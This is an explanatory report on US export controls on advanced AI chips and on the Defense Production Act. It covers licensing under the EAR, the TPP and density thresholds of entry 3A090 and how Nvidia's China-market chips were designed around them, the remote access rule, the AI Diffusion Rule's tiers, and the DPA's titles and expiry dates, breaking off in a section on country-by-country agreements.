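# US Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and the Defense Production Act

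## The two laws and why they reach AI

The United States government shapes the development of artificial intelligence for national security largely through two bodies of law. Export controls limit who abroad may buy, receive or rent the specialized processors that AI models run on. The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) gives the president powers over domestic industry for national defense, such as surveying companies, putting government orders ahead of all others and paying for new production. Neither is a general law on AI, but presidents of both parties have used them on AI companies because they already existed and give the executive branch wide discretion.

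Export controls on goods with civilian and military uses rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the detailed rules under that statute, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and licenses chip shipments. BIS also does much of the daily work under the Defense Production Act (DPA), including running the main system for priority orders and conducting compulsory industry surveys, which can require a company to report on its business.

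### Why compute became the point of control

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models, and the most capable models need a great deal of it. Meta reported that it trained Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in July 2024, with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations on more than 16,000 H100 chips. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and in practice perhaps 40 percent of that. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the training would take one chip about 3,000 years and 16,000 chips about ten weeks. Producing an answer with a finished model takes far less compute than training it, but a popular service answers millions of people, and its operator may need as many chips for that as for training.

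The other ingredients of a model are hard to keep inside a border. People can share research ideas in conversation, and a finished model is a file that anyone with access can copy. An AI chip (also called an accelerator) is a manufactured object with a serial number, and it can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Frontier training requires thousands of these chips together in a building with a very large electricity supply. Officials can count chips at the factory and estimate what a given number could train.

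AI chips also come from only a few companies. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of the world's AI chips but owns no factory that could make them, so TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. AMD, Google and Amazon also design AI chips and mostly rely on TSMC. The chips need high-bandwidth memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC's most advanced production lines depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. The main Chinese alternative is Huawei's Ascend line, whose main manufacturer within China is SMIC. Rules that bind a handful of firms in a few allied countries can therefore reach most of the world's supply.

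Nvidia names its chip designs by generation, and much of the policy debate is about which generations a buyer may have. Ampere came first, in 2020, with the A100. Hopper followed in 2022 with the H100 and later the H200, which has more and faster memory. Blackwell, announced in 2024, includes the B200 and B300, and Rubin follows Blackwell. Nvidia also made slower or otherwise limited versions for the Chinese market, including the A800, H800 and H20, each designed to fit the rules in force at the time.

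Restricting compute is still an imperfect way to control AI. Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of performance with fewer operations, so a fixed stock of chips supports better models each year. Supporters of the controls reply that the side with more chips can use the same improvements and keep its lead. That reply is reasonable, but it assumes that a relative lead is what matters. If the worry is that a rival will reach some particular dangerous capability at all, efficiency gains mean the controls can only delay it. Regulators also can't tell from a count of chips leaving the factory where a chip is two years later or who is renting it.

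### From an item to a license

A license is BIS's permission for a particular export, reexport (a shipment from one foreign country to another) or transfer within a foreign country. Most American exports don't need a license. Whether an export needs one depends on the item, its destination, its user and its use. To see how these factors combine, suppose a distributor wants to sell servers with Blackwell chips to a data center operator in Malaysia.

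The distributor starts with the item. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled goods, each with a classification number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090. A chip's place on the list depends largely on its total processing performance (TPP), the regulations' measure of computing power. The first such controls date from October 7, 2022, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised them.

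The license requirement also depends on the destination. Until November 2026, the listed chips needed a license for about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Malaysia was not among them. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 added Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because chips there were at risk of diversion to forbidden buyers or uses. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for qualifying buyers with an American headquarters or parent. The distributor therefore probably needs a license now, though a month earlier the destination alone would not have required one.

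BIS's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have gone much further, requiring licenses worldwide and treating countries differently by tier. Most of its requirements were to take effect on May 15, 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it.

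An export can require a license because of who the user is, even if the destination country does not trigger the requirement. If the Malaysian operator's ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country in Country Group D:5 (the countries under a US arms embargo), the distributor needs a license wherever the servers are going, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the requirement by ordering through a subsidiary in Frankfurt.

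Use is the hardest of the four to check because it often hasn't happened yet. The 2022 rule already covered certain chips bound for supercomputers and semiconductor production. The November 2026 rule added data centers that give companies from the restricted countries remote access to large amounts of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the new license requirement depends on the exporter's "knowledge" of that use. The EAR define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, so an exporter can't avoid the requirement by ignoring warning signs. BIS expects the distributor to obtain and keep records of how the data center checks its customers. If the data center cannot or will not give enough information, the distributor has a red flag to resolve before shipping.

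For years, rented computing capacity was a gap in this scheme. The EAR cover the movement of goods, software and technology, and BIS had advised that a company selling computing capacity ships none of these to its customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) contrasts that position with the new rule.

If a license is necessary, the distributor applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which reviews the application with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. The regulations state in advance how favorably officials will review each kind of case. An applicant facing a presumption of denial should expect a refusal, while case-by-case review leaves the outcome open. BIS can therefore tighten or loosen controls by changing the review policy, without changing which exports need a license. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License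 Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still needed a license for those chips but had a better chance of getting one.

### Reaching a single company

General rules take time to write and apply to everyone. BIS has two instruments for a narrower target.

The Entity List is a public list of foreign companies, institutes and people. Sending a listed party the items specified in its entry requires a license, even if those items otherwise wouldn't need one. In October 2023 BIS added two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. The most important consequence, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes, was that foundries making chips for these firms would need a BIS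 license before sending them the finished product. A US listing could therefore cut a Chinese designer off from a factory in Taiwan. The list's weakness is that it applies to named parties, so a determined buyer can set up a new company under a different name.

BIS uses an is-informed letter to tell one seller that it now needs a license for named items, without issuing a public rule. Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that the government had informed it on August 26, 2022 of a new license requirement for A100 and H100 chips bound for China and Russia. The public rule followed six weeks later. A letter is faster than a public rule, which a company could see coming and rush out its stock. But a letter binds only its recipient, so BIS has to write separately to each competitor (AMD disclosed a similar notice at the time). Outsiders learn the terms only if a recipient discloses them.

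### The three living parts of the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950 to supply the Korean War. Three of its original seven titles remain. Administrations have since used the law for purposes as different as missile production and baby formula deliveries, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2025 briefing *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*.

Title I covers priorities and allocations. The government can place a priority-rated order, which a company must accept even if its order book is full and must fill before its other orders. Allocation goes further and lets the president direct the distribution of scarce materials, services and facilities. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) quotes the findings that limit Title I. The material must be "scarce and critical," and the government must be unable to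 meet defense needs without significant dislocation of the civilian market. Title I is the part of the act best suited to compelling a company to supply the government, as the Pentagon threatened to do with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

Title III lets the president offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to expand production needed for national defense. Recipients must generally be businesses in the United States or Canada, or in some circumstances in Britain or Australia. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal year 2020, including $10 billion in the 2021 pandemic relief law, and the Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027. Its uses have also widened. In July 2025 the department agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare earth mining company,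 although Title III does not explicitly mention equity investments. In October 2026 the administration announced up to $150 million for oil refineries (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026).

Title VII contains the general provisions, which have mattered as much for AI as the other two titles. Section 705 lets the president obtain information from any person as necessary to administer or enforce the act, and anyone who refuses can be fined up to $10,000. BIS relied on this power when it proposed a reporting rule for AI developers in 2024. Title VII also allows voluntary agreements, in which competing companies coordinate under government supervision with some protection from antitrust law.

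Title VII also defines "national defense," which determines how far the whole act reaches. The definition includes military and energy production, homeland security, space, the protection of critical infrastructure and "any directly related activity." It doesn't mention AI, but a government lawyer could easily argue that it covers a model with military or cyber uses. Critics object to this breadth. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that the act has become a general-purpose tool that presidents of both parties use to subsidize favored industries. The act's defenders consider the breadth necessary to maintain an industrial base that the market would not maintain by itself. The refinery money makes Grabow's description hard to dismiss, though a subsidy that a company may decline raises different concerns from an order it must obey.

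### An act with an end date

ECRA is permanent, but most of the DPA is temporary, and Congress has reauthorized parts of it at least 53 times since 1950. Congress did not renew the act before its term ended on September 30, 2025, and most of its powers lapsed until a funding law revived them that November. That law extended the act to January 30, 2026, and Congress later extended it to September 30, 2026. The Congressional Research Service identifies only one other lapse in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991.

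Four sections of the act do not expire: section 104, which bars wage and price controls without Congress's approval; section 707, which shields companies from liability for obeying orders under the act; section 708, on voluntary agreements; and section 721, the basis for government review of foreign investments. The survey power in section 705 does expire, as do the authorities for priority orders and Title III funding. A reporting duty that rests on section 705 alone therefore loses its legal basis whenever Congress misses a renewal deadline.

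Congress acted early the next time. Section 2004 of a stopgap funding law moved the act's expiration from September 30 to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, September 1, 2026). The president signed the law on September 2 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). Government funding also runs out on December 11, which ties the act's renewal to the budget talks. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) included another short extension into early 2027 among the likely outcomes for the expiring programs.

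A proposed longer renewal, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would extend the expiring powers to September 30, 2031, raise the fine for refusing to provide information to $100,000, and limit the use of Title I to declared national, natural-disaster or public health emergencies. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but the Congressional Research Service noted that the Senate still had no companion bill in mid-August.

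### Timeline, 2022 to 2026

- **October 7, 2022:** BIS issues the first controls on advanced AI chips.
- **October 25, 2023:** BIS publishes a revised and wider version of them.
- **October 30, 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which uses the DPA to require reports from AI developers.
- **January 15, 2025:** BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **January 20, 2025:** President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
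- **October 1, 2025:** Most of the DPA lapses, until Congress revives it in November.
- **January 15, 2026:** BIS opens certain chip exports to China to case-by-case review.
- **June 2026:** The government briefly applies export controls to AI models.
- **November 19, 2026:** The remote access rule takes effect and rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **December 11, 2026:** The DPA's temporary powers reach the end date set in September.

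## Performance thresholds that decide which chips are controlled

To find out whether a chip needs a license, an exporter starts with entry 3A090 of the control list. The entry sorts chips by two numbers that anyone can calculate from published specifications: total processing performance (TPP), and performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's relevant area in square millimeters. BIS introduced the entry in October 2022 and rewrote its criteria in October 2023, and Nvidia redesigned its chips for China after each version. In January 2026 BIS set a separate, much higher pair of ceilings that affect how favorably officials review a sale to China.

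### Classifying a chip under entry 3A090

Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprints the whole entry as it stood in February 2025. The license requirements printed there are partly out of date, because the November 2026 remote access rule replaced the worldwide requirement with narrower ones, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. To classify a chip under the February 2025 text, an exporter takes five steps:

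1. Confirm that the product is a processor of a kind the entry covers. The list is broad and includes graphics processors, Google-style tensor processors, programmable chips and custom AI chips.
2. Calculate the TPP of one chip, using the highest performance the manufacturer claims.
3. Divide the TPP by the chip's relevant area to get its performance density.
4. Compare both numbers with the thresholds. A chip falls under paragraph .a if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. It falls under the weaker paragraph .b if its TPP is from 2,400 up to 4,800 and its density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density from 3.2 up to 5.92.
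5. Check whether the manufacturer designed or marketed the chip for data centers. If it did not, and the TPP is under 4,800, the chip is outside both paragraphs.

A data-center chip under paragraph .a needs a license for the destinations on BIS's list. For a data-center chip under paragraph .b, the October 2023 rule created a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing. An exporter shipping to China under that exception notifies BIS and waits 25 days while the agencies decide whether to object.

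Whether a chip is meant for data centers matters mostly for gaming hardware. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has a TPP of about 5,300, so the entry still covers it even though Nvidia didn't build it for data centers. Nvidia later sold a slightly slower card in China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

The thresholds apply to each chip separately. A single 3A090 chip is enough to bring a computer under entry 4A090, and BIS refused a request to exempt civilian computers that contain only one such chip. But exporters do not add up the performance of chips in the same server, so eight chips that each fall below the thresholds remain outside the entry.

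### How TPP works

The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, summed over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third (D = A × B + C). Nearly all the arithmetic in an AI model is this step repeated. Manufacturers count it as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2 in it. A chip's data sheet usually lists the doubled figure, 2 × MacTOPS.

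Bit length is the number of binary digits used to store each number going into the multiplication. A chip can do roughly twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, because each one takes about half the circuitry and half the data. Without a correction, the same chip would look twice as powerful when its maker quoted the 8-bit figure. Multiplying by bit length cancels the difference. Nvidia's data sheet for the A100 gives 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 624 trillion at 8 bits:

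- 312 × 16 = 4,992
- 624 × 8 = 4,992

The same arithmetic at 16 bits gives the other chips:

- H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800
- H200: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800
- H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368

The H100 and H200 come out equal because they have the same processor and differ only in their memory.

Nvidia advertises the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but that figure assumes sparsity, a technique that skips calculations in which some of the numbers are zero. The regulation uses the figure without sparsity, which is half as large. A chip's TPP can also differ between number formats. Nvidia gave its B300 extra capacity for 4-bit arithmetic, so its 4-bit TPP is about 50% higher than its 8-bit TPP. The exporter has to use the highest TPP, even if the customer plans to work in another format.

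A later rule allows a rough check on the H100 figure. BIS set its threshold for remote access through data centers at 12 million TPP. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), citing TechCrunch, equates that to about 750 H100s or H200s, or about 16,000 TPP per chip.

### How performance density works

Performance density is TPP divided by "applicable die area". A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. The area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the surface and are used in all recent advanced processes.

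The H20 and H100 use the same Hopper design, with a die of about 814 square millimeters, but Nvidia disabled much of the H20's arithmetic capacity. The disabled circuits still count as area:

- H20: 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9
- H100: 15,800 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

The H20 has a low density because its die is large for its computing power. A chip with the H20's computing power and the H100's density would have a die of only about 120 square millimeters and would fall under paragraph .a. A chip with a TPP of 2,368 needs more than 740 square millimeters to stay below a density of 3.2, so the density test makes a seller use a lot of expensive silicon for a weak chip.

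### October 2022 and the A800 and H800

The first version of the entry, which the Bureau of Industry and Security published in October 2022, covered a chip only if it reached both 4,800 "bits x TOPS" and a total transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) to other chips. "Bits x TOPS" was an earlier name for nearly the same measure as TPP. The transfer rate included all inputs and outputs except connections to volatile memory.

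Connection speed was relevant to the controls because training a large model means splitting the work among thousands of chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results. If the connections are slow, chips sit idle while they wait for one another. A fast processor with slow connections should therefore be less useful for frontier training than for work that fits on a few chips.

The A100 met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992 and a 600 GB/s link to other Nvidia chips. Since exporters needed a license only for chips that met both, Nvidia could avoid the requirement by slowing the link without changing the processor. The A800, which appeared within about a month, was an A100 with the link cut to 400 GB/s. The H800 followed in 2023 as an H100 with its link also cut to 400 GB/s. Adding the H800's ordinary 128 GB/s connection to the server's main processor brought its total to 528 GB/s,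 still below the limit.

The H800 had more than three times the total processing performance of the A100, which the rule had just restricted from sale to China. Slower links make large training runs less efficient, but engineers can recover part of the loss by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data. Within a year, the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that the connection test left too many chips uncontrolled. In its October 2023 rule, it wrote that it had learned of additional chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

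The 2022 version also had a smaller defect, which was that it took the bit length from the longest input or output of an operation. AI chips commonly multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the results in 32 bits, so a literal reading could double a chip's score. Commenters told BIS that the calculation was unclear, and the current definition takes the bit length only from the inputs to the multiplication.

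### October 2023 and the H20

The October 2023 rule dropped the interconnect test, as the National Law Review describes, so a chip with a TPP of 4,800 fell under the entry however slow its links were. This covered the A800 and H800. In one of its replies to commenters in the rule, BIS says it "retains this parameter", but the new control text contains no transfer-rate test.

BIS added performance density to stop buyers from replacing restricted chips with a larger number of smaller ones. If a designer splits an A100 into two equal chips, each has a TPP of 2,496, well under 4,800, but its density stays at about 6.0 because computing power and area are both halved. Each half still falls under .a because its TPP is above 1,600 and its density is above 5.92. A quarter of an A100 has a TPP of 1,248, below the 1,600 minimum, so it is outside the entry at any density, though a buyer would have to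 connect four times as many chips.

Nvidia responded with the H20, which falls just below two thresholds in paragraph .b. Its TPP of 2,368 is under the 2,400 in the first half, and its density of 2.9 is under the 3.2 in the second half, so exporters didn't have to notify BIS. Two smaller data-center chips from the same effort were as close to the thresholds. The L20 had a TPP of about 1,900 and a density of about 3.1, and the L2 had a TPP of about 1,540.

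The new test did not count interconnect speed or memory, so Nvidia could also keep both high. The H20 lacks most of the H100's arithmetic performance, but it has the same 900 GB/s link, more than twice the speed of the H800's, and more memory with higher bandwidth than the original H100. The H20 remained outside the entry's thresholds, but in April 2025 the government imposed a license requirement on it through an is-informed letter to Nvidia.

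### January 2026 and the ceilings for China

The January 2026 rule kept the existing definition of a controlled chip and introduced a case-by-case review. To qualify for the review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s. DRAM is the working memory that holds a model's data while the chip computes, and bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can read or write that data.

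The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of qualifying chips. The H200 is well below both ceilings, with a TPP of about 15,800 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The MI325X is closer to them, at about 20,900 and 6,000 GB/s, so BIS appears to have chosen the ceilings to admit it. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 exceeds both ceilings.

The definition of memory bandwidth is meant to prevent another redesign to avoid the threshold, so it covers memory both inside and outside the chip's package. A manufacturer can leave out memory that the chip reaches over an interconnect only if it counts that traffic as interconnect bandwidth. The applicant must report the interconnect bandwidth and the memory capacity, but the rule sets no maximum for either.

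To qualify, a chip must also already be on sale in the United States, and the applicant must explain any change to its specifications since launch. The total computing power shipped to China in that product can't exceed half of what American customers have received. A chip sold only in China, as the A800, H800 and H20 were, would appear to fail these conditions no matter how slow it is.

The table applies each version of the test to the server-module form of each chip. The H200 and B200 came out after the 2022 test ended, so their entries in that column are hypothetical.

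| Chip | TPP | Density | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | October 2022 test | October 2023 test | January 2026 ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 | Controlled | Controlled (.a) | Below both |
| A800 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 | Outside | Controlled (.a) | Below both |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Controlled | Controlled (.a) | Below both |
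| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | Outside | Controlled (.a) | Below both |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | Outside | Outside | Below both |
| H200 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | Controlled | Controlled (.a) | Below both |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 22 | 1,800 | about 8,000 | Controlled | Controlled (.a) | Above both |

Falling below both thresholds means only that a chip meets the performance conditions for case-by-case review. The same measures have since appeared in trade policy. EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* reports that a 25 percent tariff on certain chip imports covers a narrow range of products, including those with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500. The H200's TPP is within that range.

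### What the measure misses

TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate. It is a reasonable guide to the chip's value for training, but a much poorer one for running a finished model.

An H20 can generate text for a single user almost a fifth faster than an H100, with less than a sixth of its TPP, because reading from memory takes much longer than the arithmetic. A language model generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes, which an H100 can read at most 48 times a second, an H20 57 times and an H200 69 times. For each token, the H20 needs more than 17 milliseconds to read the parameters but only half a millisecond to do the arithmetic, about 140 billion operations.

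The H20's advantage shrinks as more people use the model. A chip can serve several users each time it reads the parameters, so the reading time stays the same while the arithmetic grows. In this simplified example, arithmetic becomes the limit for the H20 at about 37 simultaneous users and for the H100 at almost 300. A fully loaded H100 could produce up to 6.7 times as many tokens as an H20. Real services fall somewhere in between, partly because the chip must also store and read the earlier text of every conversation. Memory capacity limits how much of this text a chip can store. After loading the 70-gigabyte model, an H100 has 10 gigabytes left, an H20 has 26 and an H200 has 71.

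Training is more like the fully loaded case, because the chip processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters and so spends most of its time on arithmetic. But the distinction between training and running a model has become less useful for policy, because developers now improve models by having them generate many attempted solutions and learn from the successful ones. Generating those attempts has the same memory demands as running a model. The 2026 ceilings account for memory bandwidth, but paragraphs .a and .b still do not.

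Buyers can also make up for weaker chips by using more of them. By TPP, 6.7 H20s equal one H100, so replacing the 16,000 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1 would take about 107,000 H20s. At their rated maximum power, the H20s would draw nearly four times as much electricity, and coordinating them would waste some of their capacity. BIS acknowledged in 2023 that a "sufficiently well-resourced actor" could train large-scale systems on the weaker chips it was then adding to entry 3A090. Substitution is easier for running models, since separate groups of chips can serve different users without exchanging much data. The entry limits the performance of each chip but not the number of chips, whereas the November 2026 data-center threshold adds up computing power across chips.

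The thresholds also become outdated as chips improve. The 4,800 threshold is just below the TPP of the A100, a chip from 2020, and equals about 30 percent of an H100's TPP and 13 percent of a B200's. Export officials have raised outdated thresholds before. In 1994 BIS's predecessor raised the threshold for a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 million theoretical operations a second (Bureau of Export Administration, 1994). In 2002 it almost doubled a similar limit for microprocessors (Bureau of Export Administration, 2002).

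The government eventually replaced the formula itself. Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old measure treated cheap, widely available machines the same as specialized high-performance computers of much greater military interest. TPP could also need replacing if peak arithmetic becomes a worse guide to what a chip can do for AI.

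### Fixed, moving and relative thresholds

A fixed threshold holds exports to the same level of performance while American buyers move on to better chips, so the gap widens every year, as intended in 2022. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had rejected the older "sliding scale" policy of staying a couple of generations ahead and wanted as large a lead as possible, and BIS described its controls as consistent with his policy. A fixed threshold also lets companies plan, though some of that planning has gone into designing chips that stay under the limits, such as the A800 and H20. The main drawback is that a fixed threshold gradually catches ordinary products. BIS excluded most gaming chips for this reason, but the RTX 4090 still crossed the 4,800 threshold. Refusing to export chips above the threshold also achieves less once a rival's own factories can make similar ones in quantity.

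A moving threshold rises as technology improves, which keeps licensing work focused on the most advanced products and lets companies sell older ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) quoted its head, Jeffrey Kessler, when it announced the January 2026 rule, as saying that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". The objection is that each increase lets the rival buy a better chip than before. If officials decide each increase separately, sellers have a reason to lobby for the next one. A published schedule avoids this but depends on forecasting the technology. The bureau has tried a schedule for a related problem. Its February 2025 text sets a number of transistors below which a factory may treat certain chips as uncontrolled, and that number rises from 30 billion to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

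A relative threshold depends on what someone else has. The January 2026 cap, for example, limits exports of each product to half the computing power shipped to American customers in that product. It adjusts automatically and, unlike a limit on each chip, restrains a buyer who makes up for weaker chips by buying more of them. The limit is only partial, however, because each product has its own cap, so exporters of H200s and MI325Xs can each ship up to half of their own American total. But the H200 cap does not count the Blackwell chips that American companies have bought, so China's share of total computing power could stay well below half.

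The choice between a fixed and a relative threshold depends on whether the controls are meant to keep a dangerous capability from a rival or to preserve a lead. A fixed threshold suits the first aim better, because a relative one rises whenever American companies buy more chips. A relative limit on total computing power suits the second aim better than any limit on single chips, but it would require BIS to know how many chips each side has, including those that Chinese companies make, rent or smuggle. The 2026 ceilings on TPP and memory bandwidth are fixed numbers with no schedule for changing them, set high enough to admit the H200 and MI325X. As Blackwell chips become the older generation, BIS will have to decide whether to raise the ceilings.

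## Control of chips made, shipped or rented outside the United States

Most chips that meet the thresholds in entry 3A090 never pass through the United States. TSMC makes an H100 in Taiwan, a contract manufacturer elsewhere in Asia builds it into a server, and the server may go to a data center in Johor, Malaysia. A Chinese company can then rent the chip's computing power without the chip entering China. BIS issued controls on manufacture and sale in 2022 and 2023, and a rule on renting in November 2026.

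### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The EAR cover goods located in the United States and American-made goods anywhere. The foreign direct product rule adds certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Under the rule's advanced computing version, the chip must be the direct product of specified American software or technology, or come from a factory whose essential equipment is itself such a product. The finished product must also fall under 3A090, 4A090 or a related entry. TSMC's advanced chips easily meet the technology condition. Their designers use software from the American companies Cadence and Synopsys, and the production lines contain machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA.

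A chip that meets both conditions is subject to the EAR, but its seller does not necessarily need a license. A seller in Taiwan, like one in California, has to check the chip's destination, user and use to find out. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope in November 2026 even as it rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

A foreign-made product normally falls outside the EAR if controlled American content makes up a small enough share of its value, usually 25 percent or less. However, a foreign-made 3A090 chip that is subject to the EAR remains so when it is built into a foreign-made board or server (The National Law Review, 2026).

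American officials cannot inspect a Taiwanese factory at will, but they can stop American companies from selling it tools, parts and software. In 2020 BIS used a version of the foreign direct product rule against Huawei, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. This leverage lasts only as long as foundries depend on American suppliers. Each use gives foreign companies another reason to look for alternatives, though TSMC does not yet have a realistic one for its most advanced lines.

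### The headquarters test

Since October 2023, a headquarters test has stopped Chinese companies from buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. The test depends on where a company's head office and ultimate parent are located, so a company founded and run by Chinese citizens can pass if both are in Singapore.

For about a year after BIS decided in May 2025 not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it was unclear whether BIS was enforcing the test, because the rule had rewritten the license requirements that contained it. In mid-2026, the Commerce Department issued guidance saying that it would enforce the requirement for companies headquartered in China, wherever their offices were. The guidance did not require data centers to stop using chips they already had. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that it was unclear how many chips had been shipped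 in the meantime.

### The presumption on foundries and packagers

A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs and may not know what the finished product will be. A customer can order pieces of silicon that look harmless and have another company combine them into an AI chip. For example, chips that TSMC made for intermediaries ended up with Huawei.

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the burden of proof on chip manufacturers. Foundries and the companies that package and test chips must presume that a logic chip made with an advanced production process falls under paragraph .a of entry 3A090 and is meant for data centers. A manufacturer can overcome this presumption if BIS has approved or authorized the chip's designer, or if the foundry or an approved packager attests that the finished chip has too few transistors to be a powerful AI chip.

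The November 2026 rule removed the attestation routes for designers with a location or ultimate parent in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil, or Country Groups D:1 (national security concern), D:4 (missile technology concern) or D:5. Those designers now generally need approved or authorized status. BIS also added a license requirement for shipping paragraph .a chips to any destination if their designer lacks that status.

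These controls affect some companies with no connection to China. Holland & Knight points out that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorized and face immediate disruption unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has already approved them. In April, BIS extended the deadline for designers to apply for approval to December 31, 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Foundries are a practical place to check because they are few and know their customers, but a small designer with a legitimate product may have to wait for a government decision before it can get chips made.

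### The AI Diffusion Rule's three tiers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) appeared five days before President Biden left office. It would have kept most large AI data centers in the United States and close allies while giving other countries limited access to chips. The rule sorted countries into three groups, commonly called tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
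|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No limit for companies based there |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the Gulf states | A default national allocation of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s |
| 3 | Macau and Country Group D:5 | Presumption of denial |

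Tier 2 buyers could obtain chips without drawing on their country's allocation. A customer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license. According to a Hogan Lovells summary on JD Supra, the exporter had to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before any such shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more. Companies that met security standards could become validated end users. According to a BIS guide, a company with national validated end user status received its own allocation in the host country, and its chips no longer counted against the country's total. American cloud companies could obtain universal status, but had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one Tier 2 country. The rule also controlled the weights of some AI models.

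Many Tier 2 governments considered themselves American allies. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in the tier, and the European Commission objected to the division of the EU's single market. Nvidia argued that the rule would drive customers to Chinese suppliers. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, warned in February 2025 that Tier 2 countries would doubt whether they could rely on the United States for computing power.

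Supporters replied that the limits were generous. The default allocation for one country was about three times the number of H100s Meta used to train Llama 3.1. They also doubted that Huawei could make enough AI chips to replace Nvidia's abroad when it couldn't meet demand at home. They were probably right about Huawei's supply in 2025, but the diplomatic objection remained, because a large allocation gave Poland little reason to accept a lower status than Germany's.

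### Country-by-country agreements

On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, saying that the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries. BIS promised a replacement, which took 18 months. In the meantime, the administration negotiated with governments and companies one at a time.

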